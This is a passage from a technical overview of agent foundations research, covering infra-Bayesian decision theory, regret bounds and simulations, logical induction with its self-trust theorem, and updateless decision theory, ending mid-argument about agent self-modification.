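Gelb uses a bet to show why this is useful. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, the powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask. The other player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet, winning $1.10 if correct and losing $1 if wrong. Omega can predict both the answers and the player's bets.

Bob is a Bayesian whose beliefs are a single probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. He assumes that his bet doesn't affect the answer. Whichever question he hears, he thinks a bet has an even chance of winning, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. If he suspected that Omega tended to ask the first question when its answer was no, he would still bet, but on no. Whatever his distribution, as long as his bet can't affect the answer, either yes or no must have a probability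 of at least one half, and a bet on that answer looks profitable.

But Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of cases, Omega asks him one that he will get wrong. His expected payoff is

1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475

per round, or a loss of $47.50 over 100 rounds.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the four combinations of answers have a probability of one quarter each, with no restriction on how Omega's choice of question depends on the answers. For each plan she might adopt, she looks for the worst distribution in the set:

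| Ingrid's plan | What Omega does in the worst distribution | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet yes on either question | Asks a question whose answer is no, if there is one | −$0.475 |
| Bet yes on the first question, refuse the second | Asks the first if its answer is no, otherwise the second | −$0.50 |
| Refuse both | Anything | $0 |

By symmetry, plans that bet on "no" do just as badly, so Ingrid refuses. In every distribution in her set, the choice of question depends only on the answers, so none of them describes Omega predicting her. The effect of a predictor still arises because she fixes a plan before taking the minimum, so the worst distribution changes whenever her plan does.

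Bob could avoid the problem by adopting the hypothesis that he will win only a quarter of his bets, whatever he bets on. This hypothesis takes almost no computation and predicts his results correctly. But Gelb argues that Bob would then have to give up his assumption about causes, because the right answer would probably have to be the opposite of whatever he bets on. The example is therefore a problem for Bayesians who keep ordinary causal assumptions, and Ingrid's advantage is that she can keep them.

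Her refusal also depends on having no unpredictable way to choose her bets. If she chose between yes and no by flipping a fair coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would win half her bets whatever Omega did, and each would be worth $0.05 on average. Appel and Kosoy deliberately leave such coins out of their agents' policies. An agent that wants to randomize has to use a device in the environment, which may be biased or readable by someone else. If Omega can predict the coin too, refusing is still best.

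If Omega is harmless and picks its questions at random, Ingrid's caution costs her $0.05 a round. She could allow for this by giving some weight to a second hypothesis, that the choice of question has nothing to do with the answers. If she gives this hypothesis weight w, always betting yes is worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w), so she would bet only if w were above about 0.905.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

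An agent also has to revise its hypotheses as it makes observations. The obvious method is to update each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the standard assumption, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, which calls it full Bayesian updating, derives it from axioms about preferences. Appel and Kosoy reject it for two reasons.

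The first problem with conditioning each distribution separately is that it throws away evidence. Suppose a set contains two distributions, one of which assigned the agent's latest observation a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. After separate conditioning, both are members of the new set, with no record that one assigned the observation fifty times the probability that the other did.

The second reason is that the agent may stop following its own plan. Appel and Kosoy show this with a fair coin and two environments. The agent sees how the coin lands and then answers "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for answering "tails" and 0 for answering "heads". The agent's hypothesis allows both environments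 without assigning them probabilities.

Before the flip, these are the expected rewards of the four plans that involve no randomizing:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always answer "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contradict the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

So the agent plans to answer "tails" whatever happens. The coin then lands heads. This had a probability of one half in both environments, so conditioning each one separately keeps both. "Heads" would now earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to its plan.

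This indifference becomes a definite mistake if "heads" earns 0.2 instead of 0 in REVERSE HEADS when the coin lands heads. Always answering "tails" is still the best plan, with a worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.35 for matching the coin. But after seeing heads, the agent switches to "heads", because the worst case is now 0.2 for "heads" and 0 for "tails".

The original plan was a hedge. Answering "tails" after heads does badly in COPY, but the agent could accept that because it would have earned a full reward there had the coin landed tails. Separate conditioning removes the tails branch, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

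Appel and Kosoy's update keeps a record of what that branch was worth. Each distribution μ in the set becomes a pair (m, b):

1. m is what remains of μ after removing every history that conflicts with the observation. The agent doesn't scale it back up, so its total is the probability that μ gave the observation.
2. b is the expected utility, under μ, of the histories that were removed, given what the agent would have done in them.
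3. The value of a choice under the pair is its expected utility under m, plus b.
4. The agent takes the lowest value over all the pairs and picks the choice for which this is highest.

In the original example, the agent would have answered "tails" if the coin had landed tails, so b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. "Tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent answers "tails", as planned. These are the figures for "match the coin" and "always answer 'tails'" in the table, so the comparison is the same after the flip as before it. The rule also gives the planned answer when "heads" earns 0.2.

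Leaving m unscaled also solves the problem of lost evidence, but only together with b. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 can contribute at most 0.01 through m. Without b, that distribution would nearly always be the worst case, so the agent would pay most attention to the distributions that had predicted worst. Adding b brings the other 99 percent of the distribution's histories into its total, and the agent's choice can change that total by no more than 0.01.

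After an update, the members of the set can have totals less than one and each comes with a constant, so they are no longer probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy call the general object an infradistribution. On AXRP, Kosoy also defined it as a rule that assigns an expected value to every possible payoff, a definition she finds more elegant. An ordinary distribution does this linearly, so the value of an average of two payoffs is the average of their values. An infradistribution may give the average payoff a higher value, which allows for hedging.

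Economists had been working on the same difficulty. Kosoy credits *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) with an equivalent rule, stated in terms of preferences between actions. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) also makes the agent stick to its plan, but by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. Which priors the rule keeps depends on the agent's preferences, the observation and the choice the agent faces.

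Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that an agent could avoid updating by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it. It would then have to plan for every possible history in advance. The update lets it work out each choice as it arises and still act as the complete policy would have required. Shimi notes that the agent must still calculate the utility of the branches it is not in, which may be hard.

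An agent that conditions each distribution separately conflicts with its future selves in the way Demski and Garrabrant warned about. The infra-Bayesian update removes this conflict when the later self has the same utility function and has only seen more.

### The truth must be in one of the sets

An agent that uses credal sets still needs some assumption about what its prior contains. Its hypothesis is true if the even-numbered bits are all 0, even when the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable. A single 1 among the even-numbered bits makes the hypothesis false, because every distribution in that credal set gave this event a probability of zero. The guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents apply when the true environment belongs to at least one of the credal sets in the prior, and they cover only the performance that set's worst case allows. In 2017, Kosoy called such a setting "partially realizable".

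This is a much weaker condition than ordinary realizability. A world that the agent can't describe exactly may still have features that are easy to compute, and a hypothesis about those can be true and usable. The agent can also protect itself against small errors by choosing looser hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis that each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before, allows an occasional 1. A ticket on bit 100 is then worth 0.99 coins instead of one.

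Related work on supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, changes the condition in a similar way. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (Cuzzolin, 2024) assumes that the training and test data come from possibly different distributions in the same credal set, and examines what realizability means in that case.

Regret theorems and experiments like those in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) address how well agents do under the weaker condition. The condition is easy to meet, because the set of all possible environments is a credal set that always contains the true one. But every policy has the same worst case under that hypothesis, so an agent with no other hypothesis would be right about the world and have no reason to prefer one action to another.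 A useful prior needs narrower sets, and an agent that relies on them assumes that its world has at least one of the regularities they describe.

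## What infra-Bayesian agents have been shown to achieve

How well an infra-Bayesian agent can act on a true but incomplete hypothesis depends on how much reward the hypothesis lets it guarantee and how quickly it learns which of its hypotheses are true.

### Regret against a guaranteed reward

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that acts in each of T rounds and gets a reward between 0 and 1 each time. A model M gives, for each action, a credal set of distributions over what may happen next. Each action has a lowest expected reward under M, and V(M) is the highest of these values. The agent's regret against M is

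Reg(M, T) = max over θ of [T × V(M) − expected total reward in θ],

where θ ranges over all environments that stay within M's credal sets. Such an environment may change over time and react to everything the agent has done.

In the slot-machine example, the left lever pays at least 60 percent of the time and the right lever pays between 20 and 90 percent of the time. V(M) is therefore 0.6, and the benchmark for 100 days is 60 coins. A player who always pulls left has no regret against this model, even if the right lever pays 90 percent of the time and a better-informed player would have collected 90 coins.

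This standard can be higher than it looks, because several models can be true at once and a good agent needs low regret against all of them. If the player's class also contains the true model "the right lever pays at least 85 percent of the time", the benchmark rises to 85 coins. Appel and Kosoy point out that such an agent also does well when the environment isn't hostile, because its average reward comes close to or exceeds the best guarantee of any true model. But if no hypothesis in the class favours the right lever, a player can meet the standard without discovering how good that lever is.

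Studies of hostile environments more often compare the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that benchmark because earlier work found robust decision problems in which regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

### The main bound

Their main theorem is about an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had designed for hypotheses that are single distributions. In each round, an estimator forecasts the result of every action. The algorithm then picks an action at random, with probabilities that balance immediate reward against information. For every model M in the class,

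Reg(M, T) ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

- β limits the estimator's total inaccuracy. This is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution that M allows.
- ε converts β into a typical error per round.
- dec(ε), the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how difficult the hypothesis class is. It is roughly the reward per round that the agent can still lose, even with the best action probabilities, when its forecasts are within ε of what a hypothesis allows. It is high if hypotheses that recommend different actions are hard to tell apart.
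- α limits the estimator's total optimism, which is how much more reward it forecast than the environment paid.
- δ is the chance that the limit β fails, and also the chance that α does. The last term allows for losing everything in those cases.

With ordinary hypotheses, accurate forecasts can't be very optimistic, so α is needed only for credal sets. Suppose a lever pays 0.8 coins on average, and the agent has a true model in which the average is at least 0.7. If the agent always forecasts 0.9, the forecast never conflicts with the model, so it counts as perfectly accurate even though the agent keeps expecting more than it gets.

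Appel and Kosoy build an estimator that controls both quantities. Like Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, it sets its forecasts as prices in a betting market where nobody can profit forever. Each model has its own bettor, and an extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and a δ of 1 percent, β is about 12 and α is about 470, which is less than 0.05 per round. The forum announcement, *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, presents this market as a close link between infra-Bayesianism and logical induction.

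How fast regret grows depends mainly on how fast the coefficient dec(ε) shrinks as ε does. If it shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √T, the usual rate for simple bandit problems. If it shrinks only as √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

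Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to two settings. One is robust linear bandits, where each hypothesis is a point in a space of Z dimensions and imposes linear constraints on the probabilities of the outcomes. Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for this setting in *Imprecise multi-armed bandits* (2024), which grows as Z² × √T regardless of the number of actions and observations. The new bound grows as Z × √T, which matches the classical result for linear bandits. Both bounds get worse when the constraints meet the edge of the space of distributions at a shallow angle. A forum post on the earlier work, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, lists the extension from credal sets to more general infradistributions as an open question.

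The second setting divides time into episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and a credal set for each transition. Over T episodes the regret is at most about H × √(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If both bounds use the same scale for rewards, the new one is smaller only after about S⁷ × A episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states and two actions, that is about 20 million episodes.

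### Trapped levers and safe ones

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports simulations from May 2026 on small problems in which no round affects the next. The simulations measure regret against the best policy for the true environment, a stricter benchmark than V(M).

In the first comparison, one lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever because that lever has the better worst case. On average, it earns at most 0.3 coins a round less than the other lever would have paid, while an agent that always pulls the first lever can earn 0.5 less.

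Each classical agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and under some of those combinations the first lever is the better choice. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage here is that it needs no prior over that range. However, it never learns, and it keeps pulling the second lever however often the first one yields a reward.

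Another test uses Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, which means taking only the opaque box when the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test did not require learning.

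The most informative experiment has one lever that pays 70 percent of the time and another that pays 30 percent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better lever also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky worlds in one set without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability for each.

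| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These Bayesian agents always take the action that currently looks best. Thompson sampling reduced the misinformed agent's median regret only slightly, to 595.2.

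The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped lever. Under those conditions, each pull of that lever adds 9.6 coins of expected regret, so the median infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once in the mostly risky setting. In the mostly safe setting, the median agent pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100.

"Worst-case robustness" therefore has two meanings in these experiments. It means the largest regret any allowed environment could cause for the levers with changing probabilities, and the high end of regret across sampled runs for the trapped levers. In every experiment, the true environment was inside the infra-Bayesian agent's credal set. Even the misinformed Bayesian gave risky worlds a weight of 1 percent, so its prior had a grain of truth. It did badly because only a catastrophe could quickly shift its beliefs. The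 simulations show the value of not committing to a bad prior, but they don't test an agent whose hypotheses are all false.

### How much caution is too much

In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. But it had almost no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition, because its only hypothesis guaranteed about 0.3 coins a round and it earned that much.

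Much of this caution comes from putting both kinds of world in a single set. Suppose the agent instead gave weight v to that set and the rest to a separate hypothesis that the machine is safe. A single pull of the suspect lever gains 0.4 coins if the machine is safe and loses 9.6 in the worst case, so the agent would choose it whenever v was below 4 percent. An agent with low regret against the separate hypothesis would also have to take advantage of a safe machine in the long run. But it might need a few hundred pulls of the suspect lever to find out that the machine is safe, so avoiding that lever can be sensible in a run of 100 pulls.

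### What good luck permits

After studying infra-Bayesianism on a research scholarship, David Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023 and made the technical case in a companion essay, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). In the essay, Matolcsi calls the general guarantees "pretty weak" but thinks the theory may bring the problem closer to a solution.

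Matolcsi's main example is a sequence with a 0 in every square-free position and a 1 everywhere else. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so every fourth digit is a 1. The agent has to guess each digit, but its hypotheses are finite-state machines, none of which can produce this sequence for long.

A classical learner can have low regret on all these hypotheses and still guess every digit wrong. For example, its policy might be to guess the opposite of the square-free pattern's next digit whenever the digits so far match the pattern. This adds almost no regret under any of the hypotheses, because they all make the pattern extremely unlikely.

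Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can rule this out. Each machine can fix some digits and leave the others open. Kosoy proved that an agent can learn such a class if the number of states is finite and the agent can always get from any state to any other. One hypothesis in the class specifies only that every fourth digit is a 1, which guarantees that a good policy gets a quarter of its guesses right. If the agent's policy contained the bad clause, the worst environment this hypothesis allows would be the square-free sequence, because it would trigger the clause, and the policy would have high regret against the hypothesis. So a low-regret agent must get about a quarter of the digits right in the long run, even though none of its hypotheses describes the whole sequence.

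But the digits the agent guesses correctly need not be the fourth digits. In *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi notes that the agent may guess 0 every time. It is then right in about 61 percent of positions, the share of numbers that are square-free, and wrong on every fourth digit. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster would have learned those digits, so the guarantee for acting is weaker than the one for predicting. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy doesn't see this as a defect, because what matters is the agent's overall success. A commenter adds that a wrong guess might make later digits easier to predict.

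Matolcsi illustrates the same slack with a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove burns its hand, so it keeps away. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, and none of its hypotheses accounts for so much good fortune. Its reward is now well above the guaranteed level, so it could touch the stove and still satisfy the regret bound.

A commenter on the essay replied that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists must also have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored the stove, and that a change in the weather shouldn't undo what it had learned. The commenter argued that a natural learning algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it wouldn't touch the stove unless a plausible hypothesis recommended it. This is reassuring about particular algorithms, but the regret bound alone still doesn't exclude the behaviour. The commenter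 also proposed a stricter standard, then withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true without any policy being optimal for both.

One possible repair is to add a hypothesis that limits the average harm from everything the agent doesn't understand. Matolcsi objects that this average needs a time frame, and that for any fixed frame, ever longer runs of good and bad luck would falsify the hypothesis. If the frame is the agent's whole life, the agent's hypothesis class could also include the hypothesis that the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life. The agent could test this only by getting burned for that long.

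Matolcsi also questions whether ordinary learners fail on the theory's motivating example, a sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 0. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that a predictor with a prior like AIXI's learns to predict those bits with near certainty, even if the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable, but no computer can run that predictor. When Matolcsi wrote, no one knew whether the result also holds if the even-numbered bits are random but usually 0, or for an agent that acts as well as predicts.

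### Wide enough to be true, narrow enough to be useful

A detailed hypothesis guarantees more than a loose one but is less likely to be true. The square-free sequence shows how an agent might get the advantages of both. If the agent's hypothesis class also contains the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth digit is a 1, the guarantee rises from a quarter of the digits to a third. Each further true regularity raises the guarantee a little more and reduces the kind of slack seen in the stove story.

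Matolcsi doubts whether a class with enough of these regularities could fit inside an agent smaller than its world. A commenter replied that it is natural to assume some prior is both rich and tractable. The commenter pointed out that simple deep-learning algorithms work across many domains, and that a version of AIXI's prior with limits on computation almost qualifies. That version fails only for reasons connected with P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. This is grounds for hope, but nobody has shown that such a prior exists or that its hypotheses would cover the real world.

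In the discussion of the non-technical essay, Matolcsi distinguished internal results, which develop the theory's own tools, from external ones, which answer questions people already had. Learning to take one box in Newcomb's problem counted as external, and regret bounds for bandits as internal. The reply was that the original goal is a theory of agents, and bandits are a first step towards it. A strong enough regret bound would be evidence that an algorithm had general intelligence, which would make it an external result. The 2025 bounds are a further step, but they still cover only bandits and episodic tasks.

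### Guarantees for algorithms nobody can run

Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient algorithm for either setting. With their estimator, going from one hypothesis to 2^50 raises β by only about 35, so the agent needs little extra data. But the estimator's market has a bettor for every hypothesis, so the agent would have to keep track of 2^50 bettors.

This is awkward because the theory uses credal sets to account for agents' limited computing power. A true hypothesis may be simple to state but take too much computation to find or act on. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve regret of order √T in episodic tasks. A fast method exists for two-player zero-sum games, but it assumes that the agent can see its opponent's moves. In the robust setting, the opponent's move is the environment's choice of a distribution, which a real agent doesn't observe.

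The 2026 simulations avoid the problem because they are small. They represent each credal set by its corner points, and updating never creates new ones. Large hypothesis classes and continuous states are listed as future work. In 2023, Matolcsi doubted that the approach was tractable and understood that Kosoy was hoping for workable approximations. Kosoy and Pathak have since worked on the question for bandits.

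### Would an agnostic bound do as well?

Agnostic learning also seeks guarantees that don't require a true hypothesis, and it doesn't need credal sets. Appel and Kosoy object that most of this work concerns value functions instead of models of the environment. It also typically needs an approximation that is good in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail in particular regions. A credal set can be narrow in some places and wide in others. Their example is a household robot that has fairly precise probabilities for the objects it moves but only a set of possibilities for what people will do.

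The two kinds of guarantee use different benchmarks. An agnostic learner's steady loss is measured against the best policy for the real environment, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner's average regret can shrink to zero even if its benchmark stays far below what is achievable in that environment. The agnostic bound is therefore better when the environment can be closely approximated everywhere and an algorithm can achieve the bound, but according to Kosoy and Pathak, the second condition rarely holds in reinforcement learning.

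## Uncertainty about what a known program will do

Credal sets let an agent represent uncertainty about facts it doesn't have. But an agent can also have all the facts and not know what follows from them. The builder of the faster slot-machine player, for example, has its complete source code but doesn't know which lever it will pull on day 100.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. They may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and they haven't done the calculation. They have to see how the coin landed to resolve the first uncertainty, but they can resolve the second, called logical uncertainty, by reasoning alone.

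Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about what a known program will output. Suppose the program computes a digit that is in fact even. Then "the digit is even" follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as every mathematical truth does, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. A reasoner who obeys the rules of probability must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2.

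### A true hypothesis that gives no predictions

Logical uncertainty interferes with learning as well as prediction, even for Demski and Garrabrant's small agent, which knows the true physics and initial state of its world. They point out that a Bayesian must know what probability each hypothesis gives to an observation before it can reweigh the hypotheses.

Suppose the slot-machine player has two hypotheses about the left lever. Either it pays at random half the time, or it pays on day n exactly when the digit of pi at position 10^(30+n) is even. On day 1 the lever pays. If that day's digit is even, the odds in favour of the pi hypothesis should double, and if it is odd, the hypothesis is ruled out. No computer can calculate pi that far, so the player doesn't know which update to make and can't use the pi hypothesis, even if it is true and started with a weight of one half.

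Here the agent has the truth in its prior but is logically uncertain. Logical uncertainty also leads to non-realizability, because a reasoner that tries to manage it with a prior finds that the truth isn't in that prior. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner treats mathematical proofs as evidence, with each new proof ruling out some of its hypotheses. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can decide every statement of a sufficiently rich theory without contradicting it. Demski and Garrabrant note that, similarly, no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that follows from such a theory.

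The reasoner must therefore choose between a distribution it can't compute and one that conflicts with some theorem. If it chooses the computable one, its prior doesn't contain "a single correct hypothesis". As it updates on more proofs, its beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching sensible estimates. This happens however simple the physical world is, so an agent could have a true hypothesis about its surroundings but no true hypothesis about mathematics.

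### A market in mathematical statements

Bayesians often defend the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has proved a theorem can always take money from someone who hasn't, so by this test only a logically omniscient reasoner is rational. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test by restricting the bookmakers to strategies that a computer can work out quickly.

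"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means that anyone may buy or sell shares at 30 cents. While a theorem prover slowly publishes results, the reasoner sets new prices each day and traders respond. A trader is a program that specifies what to buy and sell on day n at any given prices, and it is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

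A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings or losses are possible if they would result from truth values for the statements that are consistent with what the theorem prover has published so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

A trader can be useful without interpreting the statements it trades. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is guaranteed to collect $1. Prices that allowed this indefinitely would violate the criterion, so the inductor has to learn to make the two prices add up to about $1.

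Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm gives every efficient trader a budget and combines them all into one large trader. Because orders must change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the large trader cannot profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true, and so at most one dollar in total.

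A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable but may contradict one another. They become fully consistent only in the limit, which no program can compute. The inductor thus avoids the choice between computability and consistency that the Bayesian mathematician faces.

If nobody can predict the distant digits of pi efficiently, the inductor comes to give each one a 10 percent chance of being a 7. If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof won't be found for centuries. For any computable function f, an inductor that works from the axioms of arithmetic also has a day-n price approaching $1 for the claim that no proof of a contradiction from those axioms has f(n) symbols or fewer. Its price for the claim that arithmetic is consistent stays strictly between $0 and $1.

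The logical inductor is not practical. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal", and no program can compute in advance how long the inductor will take to learn a given pattern.

### What an inductor expects of its later self

The probability a logical inductor gives a statement today is roughly the probability it expects to give it later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that this property isn't enough for a reasoner to trust its future judgement. For example, a reasoner could give a statement a 50 percent chance while being sure that by next year it will have found the answer and reacted insanely, assigning a probability of 0 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected future probability is 50 percent, the same as today's, but it doesn't trust its later self.

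Their self-trust theorem rules this out. For a statement φ, a probability p and a later day f(n),

E[true(φ) × I] ≳ p × E[I].

- E is the inductor's expectation on day n.
- true(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.
- I is 1 if the price of φ on day f(n) will be clearly above p, and 0 if it will be clearly below. In a narrow band around p, it rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line.
- ≳ means that any shortfall on the left side shrinks to zero as n grows.

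Both φ and p may change from day to day, as long as an efficient program generates them. Dividing by E[I] shows that, roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would give φ a probability of at least about p now. The insane reasoner fails this test when p is 0.9, because I is then 1 only when φ is false, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

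The narrow band is needed for statements that refer to the inductor itself, such as "on day f(n), the price of this statement will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learned that the later price would be exactly 50 cents, it could conclude that the statement was false and would be right to disagree with its later self. Without the band, the theorem would require it to agree. With the band, it learns only that the later price is very close to 50 cents, which doesn't determine whether the statement is true, so it assigns the statement a probability of about 50 percent.

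The inductor trusts the conclusions of its later self, which has had more time to compute, even though it can't yet predict them. This is an advance on the proof-based agents, which could not assume that whatever a reasoner like themselves proves is true. But the later self is the same algorithm run for longer, and the trust covers only the later self's beliefs.

Trusting a later self's actions takes more than trusting its beliefs. The theorem prover eventually settles many of the statements in the market, so a trader who spots a bad price gets paid. But if the agent pulls the left lever, nobody ever collects on a bet about what the right lever would have paid, so a badly wrong price can last forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", meaning what would follow if something false were true. "I pull right" is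 false for an agent whose program makes it pull left. Even a later self with excellent beliefs could pursue a different goal or put off pressing the button forever.

### Trust for a fixed number of steps

A tiling theorem exists for agents built on logical inductors, but it holds only in a narrow setting. Each day the agent chooses action 0 or action 1, whichever the inductor expects to lead to higher utility. Utility is a computable function of the infinite sequence of actions, and actions far in the future matter less and less. The inductor's traders have access to past actions.

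According to the theorem, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by letting another efficient program choose its next k actions, even after rescaling utility to allow for the shrinking stakes. The proof extends the agent's trust in itself one day at a time, so the agent trusts itself for two days because it expects that tomorrow it will trust itself for one.

The theorem assumes that the agent expects as much from "whatever action I choose" as from the better of the two specific actions, even in imagined histories where B chose some of the earlier actions. This assumption fails if the environment simulates the agent and penalizes whichever action the simulation picks. The agent might then expect 0 from "whatever action I choose" and 0.5 from each of the two specific actions.

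B must also be blind, so that the agent can work out B's actions in advance. The proof would fail if B responded to observations or consulted the inductor's prices. The agent can therefore compare itself only with programs it can simulate, which excludes the case that Vingean reflection is about.

The number of days of trust also cannot grow with n, because each day depends on an approximate equality that takes time to become accurate. If new equalities keep being added, there may never be a day when all of them are accurate enough. Similarly, a swimmer can be certain that steady swimming would reach a distant island and still stay on the beach, because they aren't confident at each stroke that they will choose to make the next. An agent that discards information has a related problem, because it can foresee that its later self will make judgments with less knowledge than it has now.

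Finally, the utility function takes only the agent's actions as input, so it can't represent an environment that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would learn to take both boxes.

### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

Demski and colleagues start from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced and which was designed for environments with predictors. It recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In their example, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the flip, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays.

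An agent of this kind should have little reason to rewrite itself, since it already does what it would have committed to. Demski and colleagues prove three versions of this claim. They assume throughout that the environment is fair, which means roughly that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation. It never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. The proof takes a few lines, but the agent has already made every decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

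The other two versions concern an agent that decides what to do in each situation separately, and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red. One theorem assumes that the agent never fails in this way, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

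Their third theorem gives the agent something to reason about. Suppose the dam controller could rewire itself on Monday so that it will open gate three if a flood warning arrives on Tuesday. The argument against doing so runs roughly as follows:

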